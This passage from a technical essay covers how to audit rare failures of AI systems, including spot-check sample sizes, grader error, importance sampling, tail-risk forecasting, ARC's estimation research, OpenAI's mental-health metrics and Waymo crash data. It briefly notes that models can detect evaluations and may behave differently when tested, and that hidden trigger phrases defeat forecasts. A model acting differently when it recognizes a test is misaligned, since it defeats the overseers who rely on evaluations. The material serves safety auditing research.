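clean checks. For a 1% limit and δ = 0.05, that comes to 528 checks per class with ten classes, 757 with a hundred and 986 with a thousand. The number per class grows slowly, but the total for a hundred classes is still about 76,000.

M has to include every class in the audit, even those that failed. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, studied the closely related problem of how common a category could be if it has never appeared in a sample. They point out that correcting only for the categories that turned out to be absent makes the bound less reliable than its stated confidence level, because the data influenced which categories were counted.

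Looking at the data repeatedly causes a similar problem. An auditor who plans to accept no failures can safely stop at the first bad answer, since the audit has already failed. If a predictor gets one answer in ten wrong, the auditor will usually find an error after about ten checks. But the auditor can't keep checking until a long enough run of good answers appears. A predictor with a 1% error rate is certain to give 299 good answers in a row eventually, and on average this takes about 1,900 checks.

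In a milder version, the auditor grades 299 answers, finds one bad, and extends the sample to 474, the sample size that allows one failure. If the error rate is 1%, the chance of passing at one stage or the other is about 7.5%, not 5%. To avoid this, the auditor can plan both looks in advance and allot half of δ to each. The class then passes if the first 369 answers are clean, or if the first 557 include at most one bad answer.

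Colombi and colleagues built a stopping rule for a different goal, which is to find every category more common than some threshold. Sampling ends once the upper bound for all unseen categories falls below that threshold. They tested the rule on data with many spurious rare categories added, as happens when laboratory errors make nonexistent species appear in the data. The rule controlled its error rate, whereas standard rules from ecology could stop too early or require far more sampling.

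### Queries that the filter misses

To draw from a class, the auditor needs a way to pick its members out of the traffic, usually a keyword search or a classifier. Any such filter will miss some. If it catches 90% of the class and 299 of the caught queries get good answers, the error rate among the caught queries is probably below 1%. Nothing in the audit limits the error rate among the other 10%, so the bound for the whole class is

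0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

The missed queries may well be the ones the predictor handles worst, since an unusual wording can mislead both the filter and the predictor.

Showing that the filter misses very little takes as many checks as an audit without a filter, though sorting a query may be quicker than grading an answer. Suppose the class makes up 10⁻⁴ of traffic and the filter must miss no more than 1% of the class, or one in a million of all queries. By the rule of three, the auditor would then have to check three million rejected queries with a more reliable method and find none from the class.

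A better design uses the filter's score to prioritize items without excluding any. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. Items with high risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample, but a small constant added to every score gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance. The system then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from unequal sampling. But if the filter gives low scores to the queries it misses, few of them will appear in any one sample.

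Test queries that developers write themselves have the same gap. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of queries does not bound the error rate on another unless we know something about how the two are related. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This was expected, since most real queries are harmless. The comparison doesn't show how well the prompts match real attacks, and Kaur found no large public collection of those.

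If nobody has thought of a class, there is no filter for it, and the auditor can only sample from all traffic and hope to notice something new. With a list of 1,000 possible kinds of failure and 10,000 graded answers, the bound from Colombi and colleagues is ln(1,000/0.05)/10,000, so any kind that never appeared probably affects less than 0.1% of answers. They also prove that when the number of possible kinds has no known limit, no useful bound like this can be fixed before seeing the data, so they offer one that depends on how often the observed kinds appeared. Either way, 10,000 checks are far too few to expect to find a class that makes up one in a million queries.

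### Graders who make mistakes

The formulas also assume that the grader is always right. A standard from the engineering standards body ASTM, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), extends them to inspectors who miss some defects. If a grader misses a share θ of bad answers, a bad answer shows up with probability r(1 − θ), and the number of clean checks becomes

n ≈ 3/(r(1 − θ)).

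If inspectors miss 20% of defects, the number of clean checks needed for a 1% limit rises from 300 to 375, which ASTM regards as not too serious. AI graders can miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, found that an AI grader caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. With a grader like that, the auditor would need 1,500 clean checks. To track misses, ASTM recommends slipping known defects in among the items to see whether inspectors catch them.

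False alarms do more damage when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches every bad answer but also flags 1% of good ones, and the true error rate is 0.1%. Among 100,000 answers, the grader flags 100 bad ones and 999 good ones, so about nine in ten flags are false. With this grader, even a perfect predictor would have only a 5% chance of passing 299 checks without a flag.

The simplest solution is to have a more careful grader review every flag, as ASTM advises. This takes little work when failures are rare, because there are few flags to review. It corrects false alarms but does not catch the bad answers that the first grader missed.

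A second approach is to correct the total. If the grader catches a share s of bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

This correction works well only when f is known very precisely. With s = 0.9, f = 1% and a true rate of 0.1%, the flagged rate is 1.089%. If the auditor believes f is 1.05%, the corrected rate is 0.04%, and if the auditor believes it is 0.95%, the corrected rate is 0.16%. By McGrath and Burke's formula, estimating f to within 5% of its value would take about 150,000 good answers. Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experience at Pinterest, where they tune the AI grader mainly to avoid false alarms. If the grader flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the correction has no flags to adjust.

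Auditing a probability is harder still, because nobody can compute the target posterior. A grader has to rely on expert judgment or wait for the outcome. If the target posterior is 0.05 and the predictor answers 0.001, harm follows only one time in twenty, so a grader who relies on outcomes misses 95% of these errors. To show that such errors make up less than 1% of the class, an auditor would need about 6,000 checks and would have to let the plans go ahead to see the results.

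### Correlated queries and recognizable tests

Test writers often produce many queries from one template, and a predictor that gets one of them right will tend to get the others right too. The usual correction divides the number of queries by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of queries in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 queries per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A clean sample of 299 is then worth about 88 independent checks, and the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If the queries in a family always succeeded or failed together, 300 queries from 12 templates would count as 12 checks, with a bound of 22%. Kaur cautions that dividing by the design effect is only a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

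The unit of counting matters for the same reason. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Claude 2, an older model from Anthropic. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the report didn't give a count of how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so nobody can work out the rate users would experience.

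A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

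## Methods that estimate rare failures from fewer samples

When an auditor samples from all traffic, almost all the queries checked are ones that the predictor handles well. Several methods are designed to get more information from each check, but each relies on an assumption that plain sampling doesn't need.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the auditor draws queries from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the change. Each query gets a weight,

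w = (its probability in ordinary traffic)/(its probability in the sample).

The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the bad answers, divided by the number of samples, n. On average this equals the true rate, because a query sampled at fifty times its true frequency counts one-fiftieth as much each time.

Suppose 0.1% of queries have unusual wording, and the predictor answers 10% of those badly and all others well. The overall error rate is one in 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 contains no bad answer about 90% of the time. The auditor instead draws 1,000 queries from a mixture in which half have unusual wording. Each unusual query has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. About 50 of the unusual queries get bad answers, which gives

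50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001.

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 530,000 checks to be as precise.

Suppose the predictor also gets one in 1,000 ordinary queries wrong, for a reason nobody suspects. The true error rate is then about 0.0011. An auditor who draws only unusual queries still estimates it as 0.0001, with a small standard error that does not reflect the errors on ordinary queries.

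Adding a few ordinary queries barely helps. If they make up 1% of the sample, the auditor grades about ten of them and has a 1% chance of finding a bad answer among them. In the 99% of audits that find none, the estimate is eleven times too low. In the other 1%, a single bad answer with a weight of 99.9 raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is about 90 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the method is still unbiased even though almost every audit is badly wrong.

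The auditor can get a guarantee if no weight exceeds a ceiling W. Any group of queries that makes up a share m of ordinary traffic then makes up at least m/W of the sample. If n checks find no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 3W/n, by the rule of three. The weights average 1, so W is at least 1, and this guarantee is never better than the 3/n from plain random sampling. Importance sampling measures failures much more precisely when the auditor knows where to look, but it adds no protection against failures elsewhere.

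### Rare outputs on a given query

A language model's failures can be rare in two ways. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model might answer the same query safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. A model might also answer a query badly every time, but seldom receive that query. The class bound concerns this second kind of rarity. The predictor Q returns one fixed probability for each query, so asking again gives the same bad answer. A guardrail that generates reasoning before its verdict could fail in either way.

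Rare outputs are easier to study than rare queries, because the auditor already has the query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When its answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

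To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers applied importance sampling to the answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by *activation steering*: they averaged the model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote. The steered model gives harmful answers far more often. The researchers weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and a separate AI judge decided whether the answer was harmful.

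Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like those the original model would give, so the weights vary more. The researchers therefore blended the steered and original models' predictions for each token, then switched to the original model alone after a set number of tokens. They chose these settings using a tenth of the questions.

Most of the estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. With 500 ordinary samples, there is only a 5% chance of seeing an answer that rare.

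The error is harder to judge for the rarest outputs, because 10,000 ordinary samples give an imprecise estimate of their true probability. If ten of the samples are harmful, the 95% interval for that probability runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. If only one is harmful, it runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. The comparison also left out questions with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The method's accuracy is therefore largely untested for probabilities below about 10⁻⁴, although some of its estimates are far below that.

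For one question about belittling people, the estimated probability for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². The researchers also had another AI model reword each question 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. The riskiest rewording of this one had an estimated probability of 0.0015, 300 million times higher. Even an accurate estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of a paraphrase.

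Steering can also miss a kind of failure, as the auditor's sample did. A steering direction that makes blunt harmful answers more common might not do the same for subtly wrong advice. Blending in the original model keeps every answer possible, but the maximum weight, W, can be very large. If the original model has a half share in the blend, each blended token can double the weight, so W can reach about a million after 20 tokens. With a W that large, 500 samples without a failure would guarantee nothing about the failure rate.

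### Forecasting the riskiest query

Developers also need to know about queries they haven't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues addressed this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by measuring how risk varies from query to query. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful output its *elicitation probability*, h. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful output, some of those queries will have a higher h than others.

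The researchers gave each query a score of −ln(−ln h), which rises with h. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, describes a common type of tail in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. For the riskiest of N queries, the line implies

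−ln h ≈ c × N⁻ᵇ,

where the ten scores determine c and b.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the queries become ten times rarer, so extending the line gives 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 queries should still expect some among a million.

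To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that a model would respond with one specific piece of harmful information. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

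The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among as many as 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about twentyfold.

A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error for the riskiest query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 1.5. However, the experiment used only 100 to 500 samples per query, too few to measure very small probabilities, so there was less room for large errors.

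The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the line. A rare class can break the second assumption even when the first holds. A class with a probability mass of 10⁻⁵ has a 99% chance of being absent from 1,000 test queries, so even if the model fails on every query in that class, the ten highest scores usually don't reflect those failures. The forecast works when risk rises gradually from one query to the next, but in a model with a hidden trigger phrase, the risk jumps suddenly.

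Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar forecast. If a share F of queries have a risk no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of N queries exceeds it is 1 − Fᴺ, which is 63% when F = 99.9% and N = 1,000. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions and reliably predicted the risk in the remaining 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original question would have had versions in both sets, which makes this an easier test than one on entirely new questions.

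### Bad answers on rare inputs

The Alignment Research Center's first experiments dealt directly with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models with one, two or four layers that always chose the most likely next token. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently from a fixed distribution, such as the frequencies of tokens in Python code, and tried to estimate how often a model would output a target token.

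Researchers ran about four billion inputs to identify target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, usually too few to produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients toward inputs that made the target token more likely. The other two did not search for such inputs. The better of those two, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any observed value of one part can be paired with any observed value of the other, so 65,000 runs give about four billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

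Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the decomposition. The simplest method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

However, a search can't always succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit cryptographic scrambling. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

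Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since developers could filter out a forbidden token. This limitation matters less for a guardrail, whose verdict may be a single token. Developers could specify a distribution of dangerous plans and estimate how often the guardrail gives them a harm probability below 2%. A program can recognize this failure without a judge. But it is hard to specify a distribution that includes dangers nobody has thought of.

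### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Two estimates of a one-in-a-million risk can both be off by a factor of ten, but the one that is too low is usually more dangerous. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule reflects this. If x is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

x − ln x − 1.

The penalty is 6.70 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.40 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real audit.

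Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a rule that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability a and an estimate b, the penalty is

∫ (u − a)/(u + s)ᵅ du, integrating from a to b.

The small shift s keeps the penalty finite when b is zero, and the exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for guessing too low than for guessing too high. Another factor makes errors count about equally at every level of rarity. The table applies the rule to a true probability of one in a million, with the shifts that Parulekar and Liu used.

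| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Ten times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| Zero | about 1,100 | about 3 million |

The rule is also *proper*, which means that an estimator can't lower its expected penalty by reporting something other than its best estimate.

Parulekar and Liu tested a new estimator on the same small models and the same range of probabilities, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. It uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with many possible internal states of the network, keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they come to producing the target token, makes random variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the states pass at each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

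The method varies internal states rather than text, so it doesn't need to find an actual input that fails, but it does need a model of how those states are distributed. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a normal curve, but on inputs made of hexadecimal characters the fitted tails still didn't match the real ones, and some estimates were far too low.

Which method did best depended on the penalty. With α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. The decomposition tends to overestimate, so it did better than splitting with α = 2. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens.

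For a guardrail, an estimator that usually overestimates risk may be the better choice even if it is less accurate overall. But overestimating in past tests doesn't guarantee that its next estimate will be an upper bound on the risk.

### Estimating risk from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Its 2024 proposal involves a hypothetical *catastrophe detector*, a second network that predicts whether a model's output would cause large-scale harm. The two networks form one larger network, with a final output of 1 for catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method would start from a known distribution of inputs and approximate the distribution of activations at each layer until it reached that output.

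For example, suppose the detector outputs 1 only when an action is extreme in 20 ways at once, and the network feature behind each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. We could not feasibly draw enough samples to measure a probability that small. But as in the case for Scientist AI, independence is hard to defend, and the estimate is far too low if the features tend to be active together.

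Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) later studied a much simpler problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method calculates how each layer changes the mean and covariance of the inputs, without running any input through the network. It can also track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate when the network is wide enough.

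Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof bounds the squared error averaged over random networks, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used more common ones.

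In tests on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

The researchers also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples would take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The new method's error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, around one in 570,000. It outperformed the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the one-in-5,700 sampling limit.

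Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks on such estimates. An estimate could include the probability of a dangerous event even if ordinary training never sampled it. A rare class would still have little weight in the average loss, so developers would also have to penalize the dangerous event heavily.

Trained networks are much harder to handle because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack. According to Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, designing good estimators for trained networks is challenging even when the networks are tiny. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods for random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, these networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and submissions close on October 17, 2026.

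*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the center's longer-term plan. The center hopes to monitor a network throughout training, identify each new structure in its weights and use that information to correct the estimator. The researcher writes that the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

Real queries also don't follow a simple formula, so the plan is to fit a model of the input distribution to samples of them, and then calculate the network's behavior on that distribution from its weights. If a class is missing from the samples, a realistic probability for it has to come from extrapolation, so rare classes remain a problem even if the analysis of the network is perfect.

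In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained networks and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

### Requirements and guarantees

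All these methods produce estimates, and none gives an upper bound on a trained model's risk that holds for failures nobody anticipated. They differ in what an auditor must have or assume.

| Method | What is rare | Access | How to recognize a failure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Output on a given query | Weights | AI judge | Steering brings out every important kind of failure |
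| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Riskiest query among many | Output probabilities or repeated samples | Specific text or key term | Same query distribution, and a straight-line tail |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Input | Weights and exact input probabilities | Automatic test of the output | The search finds inputs that fail |
| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Input | Internal activations and sample inputs | Automatic test of the output | Two parts of the internal state are independent |
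| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Input | Internal activations and sample inputs | Automatic test of the output | The fitted distribution has the right tails |
| Tracking cumulants (Wu and colleagues) | Input | Weights and a formula for the inputs | Mathematical formula | The weights behave like random ones |

An auditor can still use estimates to identify a suspicious class of queries, then obtain a guarantee by spot-checking fresh queries from it. When Angell and colleagues sampled normally from the rewordings with the highest estimated risk, harmful answers appeared after fewer samples. If 299 independent checks find no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on that class's failure rate is 1%, however inaccurate the estimates were.

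## Rare high-stakes cases in systems already in use

Developers of widely used AI systems already face rare, high-stakes queries. People sometimes write to ChatGPT during a mental health emergency, for example, and a bad reply could contribute to a death. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Those rates amount to 100,000 and 500,000 messages per billion.

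The mass of a class depends partly on whether we count messages or people, and OpenAI's shares are larger when it counts people. In a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### How OpenAI measured the failures

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what these conversations look like and how the model should respond, then estimated how often they occur in real traffic. It warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when something is this rare. Its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, the false alarms alone would make up 0.01% of messages, as much as the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. Missed cases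 would lower the estimate, and OpenAI gives no figures for either kind of error.

A random sample of 1,800 messages has about an 84% chance of containing none with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI instead checked replies in difficult conversations on these subjects. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses, and OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations of each type.

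| Type of conversation | Responses that experts graded | Drop in bad responses from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5 (experts) | Failure rate in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 | Estimated drop in bad responses in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 73%, then 8% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 23%, then 9% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 507 | 42% | 50%, then 3% | 80% |

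The failure rates of 8% and 9% come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses, so they don't apply to ordinary use. The figures for real traffic are relative, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 65% drop could take the class error rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Among 100,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the first drop would leave 3,500 bad replies and the second would leave 350.

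Improvement on the tests also doesn't reliably predict improvement in use. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the tests but by 65% in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the two figures were close, at 61% and 65%.

The experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses. If they made mistakes independently, and equally often on good and bad responses, each would be wrong 13% to 18% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects cases with no settled right answer. Either way, one verdict per response from these experts couldn't show that an error rate is below 1%.

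### The limit for one message in 10,000

The limit p ≤ ε/t can be applied to these classes only as an illustration, because ChatGPT has no ε in this sense. OpenAI doesn't train it to match a target posterior, and a reply to someone in distress isn't a probability. Suppose instead that a predictor received the same messages and estimated the probability that each user was in danger. As before, an answer of 0.01 where the target posterior is 0.9 has a loss of 3.82 nats. If a class makes up 0.01% of messages, a guarantee that the average loss is at most ε can't rule out this error across the whole class unless ε is below 0.0001 × 3.82, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

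| Class | Share of messages | ε at which protection begins (nats) | Largest class error rate if ε = 0.001 | ε needed to keep the error rate below 1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 87% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 52% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

OpenAI started with psychosis and mania partly because they are relatively common as mental health emergencies go. Many other dangerous classes are probably rarer.

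### Danger that depends on earlier messages

Some high-stakes queries look harmless on their own. An ordinary question about medication can mean something different if the user described suicidal thoughts an hour earlier. An auditor who samples single messages would overlook such a case or grade the reply as good.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use these earlier signs. For signs that appear in separate conversations, a second model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time when there is a serious safety concern.

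In internal tests of difficult cases, safe responses within one long conversation improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves a 10% failure rate. OpenAI gave no new estimates of how common these conversations are.

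### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Driverless cars are easier to audit than chatbots, because a serious crash is much easier to recognize than a bad reply. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet does no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

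A real fleet will probably have some deaths, which sharply increases the distance it must drive. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. At 5% below the human rate, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test-driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

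Google's project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles came from running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after release. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they come from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

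| Outcome | Human drivers (estimated) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 440 | 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed much less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

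Injuries can be compared much sooner than deaths because they are far more common. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for reported injuries is 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show at the usual 95% standard that a fleet matches it. At the national rate, there would be only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would have just missed the 95% standard, since human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of the same result. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

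The low number of serious injuries is a good sign for deaths too, but using it as evidence assumes that the two fall together. A car could avoid most serious crashes and still handle one rare, lethal situation badly.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026 and describes causation as unproven. News reports cover fatal crashes in three cities:

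- San Francisco, January 2025. NBC Bay Area called this multi-vehicle collision the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. According to Reyes Law, the station also reported that Waymo did not get the blame.
- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025, which Boing Boing (2025) covered.
- Dallas, August 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that the Waymo was not at fault.

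The Dallas crash happened after Waymo's mileage count ended, so only two such crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles counted. The exact 95% interval for the rate of such crashes runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The data are therefore consistent with a rate far below the human benchmark or more than twice the benchmark. The comparison is also rough, because the benchmark counts deaths on all roads, whereas Waymo's safety data count crashes on city streets only.

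An audit that used the spot-check method and allowed up to two deaths would need about 578 million miles to show a death rate below the benchmark of 1.09. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the benchmark, Waymo would have about an 87% chance of passing. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months up to March 2026. At that pace, Waymo would cover the remaining distance in less than two years.

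A car can be in a crash without causing it. Arizona's Family, a local news outlet, investigated 71 crashes that had police reports, and officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of them, according to Boing Boing. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids disputes about blame but doesn't measure the share of dangerous situations that the car handles badly.

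### Differences that the overall crash rate hides

Waymo's overall 82% reduction in injury crashes combines very different results. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404, a 96% reduction. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, a 48% reduction.

Conditions that the cars haven't met don't affect the average. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, for example, so the figures give no direct evidence about driving in snow. Waymo also pools miles from successive software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. A rare fault in the newest version could therefore have almost no effect on the total.

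Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that both the net failure rate and "risk hot-spots" matter for public acceptance. One of his examples is risk transfer, in which a system makes some people safer at the expense of others.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failure over a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

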